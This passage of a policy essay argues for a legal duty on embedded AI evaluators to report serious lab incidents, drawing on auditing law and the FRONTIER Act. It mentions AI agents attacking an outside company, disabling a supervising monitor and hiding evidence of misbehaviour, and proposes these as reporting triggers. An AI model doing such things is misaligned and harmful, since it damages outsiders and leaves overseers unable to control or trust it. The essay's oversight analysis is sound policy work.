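| A duty removes the limit on disclosure | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Access doubles and there is a duty | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Access doubles, but evaluators notice only 40% | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| There is a duty, but labs halve access | 15 | 9 | 9 |

Doubling access doubles the number of reports, and so does removing the limit on disclosure. Doing both quadruples the number, but almost two-thirds of the incidents still go unreported.

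The fifth row is realistic. If a team of six receives twice as many records, it will read each one less carefully or have AI read more of them, and AI made many mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation.

The last row shows the main risk of a duty to report. If labs respond by cutting access in half, the number of reports doesn't change. If they cut it further, the authorities know less than before. The authorities would also lose whatever evaluators might have learned about general risks with their earlier access.

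The calculation is too optimistic because it treats all incidents as equally important and equally likely to fall within an evaluator's access. Suppose ten of the 100 incidents are severe, and evaluators have access to only one of those ten. The chance that an evaluator notices and discloses that one is 30%. A duty to report would raise the chance to 60%, but it would not affect the other nine.

The worst incidents may well be the most likely to fall outside the agreed scope. A lab that knows it had a disastrous week has a reason to leave that week out. A lab acting in good faith may also keep outsiders away from its most capable unreleased models because those are the most valuable to steal. Evaluators also agree on the scope before the work starts, so the scope will tend to cover dangers that people have already thought of. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, Apollo's staff might never hear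 of a severe incident involving a model outside the agreed list, even if it happened while they were in the building.

### Whether labs would give evaluators less access

If evaluators had to report every serious incident but hosting them remained voluntary, labs would probably give them less access. A lab could, for example, invite an evaluator to test finished models but keep her away from its logs. Anthropic's decision not to give Britain's AISI its Mythos 5.1 model shows that even a government institute can lose access at short notice.

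The best reply is to make access mandatory as well. Banks open their records to examiners because the law requires it. A law could likewise require each lab above a certain size to host an evaluator with access to incident logs, monitoring records and staff, and could bar the lab from ending her access because of a report. It would also have to let her choose some of the models and dates she examines. Otherwise, the lab could comply by showing her only the records it was happy for her to report.

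The FRONTIER Act could be a step in this direction if Congress passes it. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would have outside experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. But they could review a framework without seeing incident logs.

If mandatory access proves politically impossible, a reporting duty alone is risky. Labs might accept it because refusing evaluators would look bad. They might also accept it on paper but narrow the scope of evaluations, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a refusal.

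A duty to report might also lead lab employees to tell evaluators less. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed his description. An engineer with those fears would have another reason to stay silent if a casual remark might reach a regulator. A law could reduce this problem by protecting employees who talk to evaluators and letting evaluators leave their names out of reports. Section 10A's neighbouring rules already require company boards to give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

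### Dependence on the labs

METR acknowledged that worrying about discouraging future invitations affected its judgment as it wrote up the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report would help with serious incidents because an evaluator would have to report them even if that put her next invitation at risk. But the same worry could still lead her, perhaps without realising it, to decide that a borderline incident wasn't serious enough to report.

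Auditors have the same conflict, since the companies they audit pay them. American law tries to limit it by having a committee of independent directors, not management, appoint the auditor and oversee its work. An AI law could go further and let a public body assign evaluators to labs, funded by a levy on all the labs. A lab would then have no say in whether an evaluator returned. This seems better than copying the auditing arrangement, because independent directors still have a reason to protect the company's reputation.

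### Too few evaluators

Few people can do this work, and METR is already struggling to hire. A reporting duty with penalties could worsen the shortage by scaring small nonprofits away from the field. It would also require evaluators to make definite judgments in a science that is still weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that moving from single models to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation.

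But evaluators wouldn't need to settle all the scientific questions to report an incident. It is much easier to recognise that a model has attacked a real company than to predict whether it ever will. The British standard of reasonable belief would suit evaluators well, because it would require them to report a well-founded suspicion even if they hadn't proved it. They would also need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, as auditors have when they report to the SEC.

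Evaluators can report incidents they happen to find with little extra work, but searching for incidents takes a lot. Without a duty to search, however, an evaluator could avoid having to report incidents by not looking very hard. A reasonable compromise would be to require a basic search, such as reviewing the lab's incident tickets and a random sample of its monitoring alerts, and leave deeper investigations to larger teams.

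The Fortune article predicts that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More people would probably enter the field, but Irregular's silence shows that a commercial evaluator can have strong reasons to protect its clients. A duty to report would therefore be more necessary in that market than it is among today's nonprofit evaluators.

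### Dangerous and commercial secrets

Labs have real secrets to protect. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of a model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, someone familiar with past dealings between labs and evaluators said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property. Evaluators have secrets too, such as the contents of their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement has to protect both sides.

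A confidential recipient would deal with most of this. The notice a company sends to the SEC under Section 10A contains little more than the names of the company and auditor, the date of the auditor's report and a summary. A first report of an AI incident could be similarly short. It would need to cover what the agent did, whether the danger was ongoing and who might be affected, but it would rarely need to include model weights or training methods. The authority could ask for more if necessary.

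The authority would need to understand the report and be able to act on it. CAISI tests models but can't demand a lab's records, while California's attorney general can demand records but doesn't test models. A government office holding many incident reports would also attract hackers, which is another reason to keep the first report short.

Security can conflict with good reporting. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators as little data as possible for a limited time. That makes a leak less damaging, but an evaluator who has had to delete her notes can't support a report that the lab disputes. The law could require the lab to preserve the relevant logs as soon as she reports an incident.

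Keeping incidents secret permanently would also repeat the weakness of bank supervision. The authority could publish an account of each incident once the lab had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed, whichever came first.

### Which incidents to report

A narrow trigger would help with several of these objections. No regulator could read detailed reports on all of the tens of thousands of incidents reportedly under investigation in September. Evaluators could have a duty to report only when, outside a simulation, an agent:

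- accessed or damaged an outside system without permission;
- disabled or evaded a control meant to supervise it; or
- hid evidence of serious misbehaviour from people.

The disabled monitor in the invented case would count as a reportable incident even though nobody was hurt and the engineer had fixed it. An agent that made up a result in a spreadsheet usually wouldn't. If an incident poses a continuing danger to outsiders, the evaluator should tell the authority and the victims immediately, without going through management and the board first. For other incidents, the evaluator could give the lab a few days to make its own report, which would keep the useful part of Section 10A.

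The narrower the reporting trigger, the more a lab and its evaluator can argue about whether an incident meets it, which is already a problem with SB 53. They would have less to argue about if the trigger described what the agent did, without any test of whether that made a catastrophe more likely.

### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators' public proposals have focused on access, publication and independence. Apollo Research describes its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, as a framework centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". The developer makes a claim about safety, the evaluator uses inside access to check it, and the public can read the result. The next day, Apollo applied the idea to scheming. It set out four claims that it thinks every developer's safety case must make, and called for persistent, deep access to check them.

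Public reports would prevent the secrecy that protects banks and their regulators. But an assessment of a claim isn't designed to give urgent warnings. If Apollo found stolen passwords while checking whether training encouraged subversion, it would need a way to alert someone before its next report. A duty to report would complement Apollo's principles in such cases.

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. (A later count of more than 200 signatures probably refers to the same letter.) The letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that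 no payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a deal announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore appears to fail the second condition, unless its business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

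American auditing law is stricter than the letter in some ways. It bans auditors from selling a client certain other services, including bookkeeping, management and the design of financial systems. The partner leading an audit has to step aside after five years. An audit firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar cooling-off rule would be useful in AI, where a lab could easily hire the person who is evaluating it. Compulsory rotation would be harder to copy while so few people can do evaluations.

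The third condition in the letter is the weakest. OpenAI already says it never makes payment depend on results. An evaluator can meet this condition and still know that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Nonprofit evaluators can have conflicts too. AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR does refuse the labs' money. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Its conflict-of-interest norms keep staff with a financial interest in a company off any evaluation of it. These are sensible rules, but each organisation writes and enforces its own. If evaluators had a legal duty to report, somebody outside the field would need to check that they met it, as the Financial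 Conduct Authority eventually did with PwC.
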